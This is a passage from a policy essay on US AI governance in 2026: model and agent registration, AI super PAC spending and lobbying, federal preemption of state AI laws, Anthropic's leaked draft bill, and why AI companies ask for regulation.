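Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered or face penalties, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. New York's home-rental law works the same way. The government could also stop a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration, since buyers would then have to stop using it. Hadfield suggests that buyers' software might check a model's registration status each time they use the model.

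Hadfield also calls for a system to register and identify agents themselves. In the case of the wrong airline ticket, the airline's website could ask the agent for its registration number and store it with the booking. The passenger would then know which company to complain to, and a regulator could count complaints about each agent without asking every provider for its records. The register would not show what the user had asked for, so it could not settle the dispute alone.

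Registration would be hardest to enforce against the people with the most reason to avoid it. Someone who runs an agent on a downloaded model might never register the agent. Airlines and banks could refuse unregistered agents only if they could recognise them. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it downloads and uses only internally.

Checks by buyers would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was using its own models and there was no buyer. To cover such cases, a register would have to include models that developers are still testing, and the government would need its own way to find out when a developer had left one off.

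## How AI companies influence the rules written for them

A legislature would have to create any register of AI models, and AI companies are spending heavily to influence legislatures. Ride-hailing companies won favourable laws by gaining users, asking them to pressure officials, hiring lobbyists and persuading states to override cities. Many of these tactics have reappeared in AI politics since 2025, with less success so far.

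### A popular product and an unpopular industry

AI has reached mass use, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But people can use a chatbot every week and still distrust the companies behind it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes growing public anger about lost jobs and about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of Uber's passengers knew the company only as a convenient ride, whereas someone who likes a chatbot may also live near a planned data centre.

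An AI company with a billion users could ask them all to write to their legislators, as Uber asked its users to do through its app. Public records make it hard to tell how often AI companies try this, because federal lobbying reports generally leave out appeals to the public. Much more is known about the companies' spending on elections and direct lobbying.

### Election spending

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2026, two networks of super PACs spent the AI industry's money.

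Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Public First started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. It has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

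The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counts a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters opposed laws like the RAISE Act.

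The networks then mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, and most of the Republicans they backed lost. It was a bad year for Republicans, so AI money may have had little to do with those losses. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Uber, Lyft and their allies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22 alone and won, but voters were deciding directly on a service that many of them used.

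AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That was more than the super PACs spent.

### Lobbying

Federal lobbying costs much less than elections, but spending on it is growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI almost doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic almost tripled its to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In the third quarter, the two companies and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more individually. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying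 as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

Public First's $15 million for Bores shows that an AI safety campaigner was exaggerating when they told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the money on both sides comes largely from people with a stake in AI companies. Ride-hailing passengers and drivers similarly depended on one business interest or another to speak for them.

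Lobbying has also affected state laws, including SB 53, the law on advanced AI that California passed in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability before it passed.

### Federal action against state AI laws

When cities were hostile, ride-hailing companies got states to preempt local rules. The equivalent for AI would be a federal law that preempts state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption have kept trying since.

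| Date | Federal move | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers seek new wording to stop states enforcing AI laws | Not law |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders a task force to sue states over AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds | In force |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
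| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules may already override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar some new state duties on AI developers | Revised in November |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models | Not law |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) is the source for the November 2025 attempt, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the Senate draft. The other entries come mainly from *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

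Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against the executive order and says the Federal Trade Commission also lacks that power.

Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC says the new version removes many safety and testing requirements. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed, because the legislature had already amended the act once.

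Congress could preempt state laws by setting either a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules, while a floor overrides only weaker ones. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, a ceiling would cancel the state's deadline, but a floor would leave it in place.

The FRONTIER Act began as a limit on what states could require of AI developers. A June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill that followed in July would have barred states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let states go further.

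A practical problem with a floor is that someone must decide which law is more protective. That would be easy if the laws differed only in their reporting deadlines, but harder if a state required faster reports about fewer kinds of incident.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented proposals the company had been advocating since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

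Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act was similar, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

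The federal government would get only a narrow power to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgement and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

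Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The Hugging Face breach in July did limited financial damage, so it would probably not have met the test by itself.

Outside evaluators would register with the department but would not have to meet any standard, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The department could not fix this later by setting standards, so Congress would have to pass another law. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

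*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the draft after several days of criticism. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough". On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it himself, and that the team had gone beyond its intended task (*Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, EconoTimes, 2026). His account makes the draft weaker evidence of his own views, but lawmakers who received it could have copied its wording whether or not he had read it.

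### What the companies ask for

In early 2013 Uber denied that California's regulator had any authority over it, whereas in 2026 several leading AI companies publicly asked for regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five developers.

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
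| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with random assignment | Opposes preemption unless federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; does not say whether it could stop a release | Independent audits | State laws as a route to an eventual national standard |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
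| Microsoft | Licences for models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing | Has criticised the current patchwork |
| Meta | No review before release; shares partly trained models with the government instead | Does not mention audits | No position reported |

The companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to stop them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Microsoft's proposal is among the strictest, but it dates from 2023.

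Anthropic says publicly that it wants an agency that can block a model, but under the draft it circulated, the agency would have had to ask a court to block one.

On 30 November 2026, several companies made new appeals for rules on AI within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government should be able to block training and releases. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with companies required to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.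 That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

Similar appeals in September had led to a voluntary agreement at the White House but no new law.

### Why would a company ask for regulation?

AI companies may want regulation because they are frightened of what they are building. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, presumably at some loss. A company that slows down alone may also lose ground to competitors, so a sincerely worried company would want a law that bound everyone. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with accepting a law that could stop a release indefinitely.

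David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the rules and startups cannot. This is a reasonable worry about any rule with a high fixed cost. A hypothetical audit cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10 percent for one earning $100 million. Exempting small developers, as California's law does, would largely solve the problem. But safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

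Some companies may simply want predictable rules. By June 2026 the Trump administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Executives who had supported the president's promise of deregulation told Politico that this improvised control was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft bill mainly to protect itself from such treatment. The requirement to go to court fits this explanation well, since it would protect a company from an arbitrary official, though it would also protect a company whose model was dangerous.

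The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes a broader objection in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). AI companies have asked for a special regulator, preemption of state laws, and immunity from antitrust rules against collusion. Teachout argues that all three would free them from ordinary law, which could be worth trillions of dollars to them, and that they could control a new regulator more easily than existing institutions. Teachout thinks technology investors came to expect such treatment after Section 230, a federal law that has shielded internet platforms from many ordinary lawsuits for three decades.

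Teachout would strengthen existing law first and add safety rules on top. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, investors will hesitate to fund a dangerous product. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. Teachout also wants to let state attorneys general and private citizens enforce the law, so that a company could not escape it by capturing a single federal agency.

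Ride-hailing supports the point about having several enforcers. British drivers won rights in court that London's licensing system did not cover, and cities that lost their powers to a state had to rely on whatever the state chose to do. The argument about liability is weaker for a catastrophe. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Private lawsuits also usually begin after someone is harmed.

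Teachout also treats the companies as more united than they are. OpenAI says it wants states to keep legislating for now, and Anthropic publicly supports keeping state laws until Congress passes something at least as strict. The original FRONTIER Act would have preserved generally applicable law. But Anthropic's draft, which limited who could suspend a model, is close to what Teachout describes.

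The last explanation is that a company cannot reasonably follow different AI rules in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for one national rulebook (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The case is stronger for AI than it was for ride-hailing, since a developer usually releases the same model everywhere at once. But state rules for advanced models still conflict fairly little. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and a company can probably comply with all of them by following the strictest one.

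### How to tell the explanations apart

A company can have several of these motives at once, and a public call for regulation is consistent with almost all of them. Support for a specific binding rule would be better evidence of its motives, particularly if the rule burdened the company.

A company that only wanted uniform rules should accept a national standard as strict as the strictest state law. If it wants a weaker one, it also wants less regulation. A company that was worried about danger should support rules that could stop its own models, and should not object to exempting small competitors whose models pose little risk. If a company accepted liability for what its models do, and enforcement by states, that would count against Teachout's explanation.

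The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, combines binding safety standards, a power to block releases and liability for harm to third parties. Lobbying for those provisions would be better evidence of a company's motives than publishing an essay about the need for regulation.

Companies' private drafts and political donations also deserve more weight than their essays. Anthropic's draft was weaker than its public proposals. Brockman helped write OpenAI's appeal for limits on superintelligence, but he is also a major donor to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation. The two positions may be compatible, since a single national rulebook could include such limits. That explanation would be more convincing if the network supported candidates who wanted them.

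Uber's history also suggests that a company may ask for regulation because it expects to help write it. Uber welcomed California's proposed rules in 2013 once it was clear that they would let UberX continue, and it later brought several states the legislation it wanted.

### Will federal law replace state law?

The record of ride-hailing and similar platforms led to the prediction that higher levels of government would displace lower ones. The many attempts at preemption fit this prediction, but none has yet produced a federal statute. None of the three main bills before Congress would preempt stronger state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls "a remarkable shift". If one of these bills passed in that form, it would count against the prediction.

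It is too early to say that the prediction has failed. California passed SB 53 only in September 2025, and states took several years to override most city rules on ride-hailing. But federal preemption is harder to win than state preemption was. Uber could win in one state legislature at a time, while AI companies need a majority in both houses of Congress. The companies also disagree about what they want, and supporting them has become politically risky.

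Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but says a federal standard could follow. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that President Trump could veto it. A deadlock would leave the state laws in place, and the longer they coexisted, the less accurate the prediction would look. But the president could also use the threat of a veto to bargain, and he might sign a federal safety law only if it overrode the state laws.
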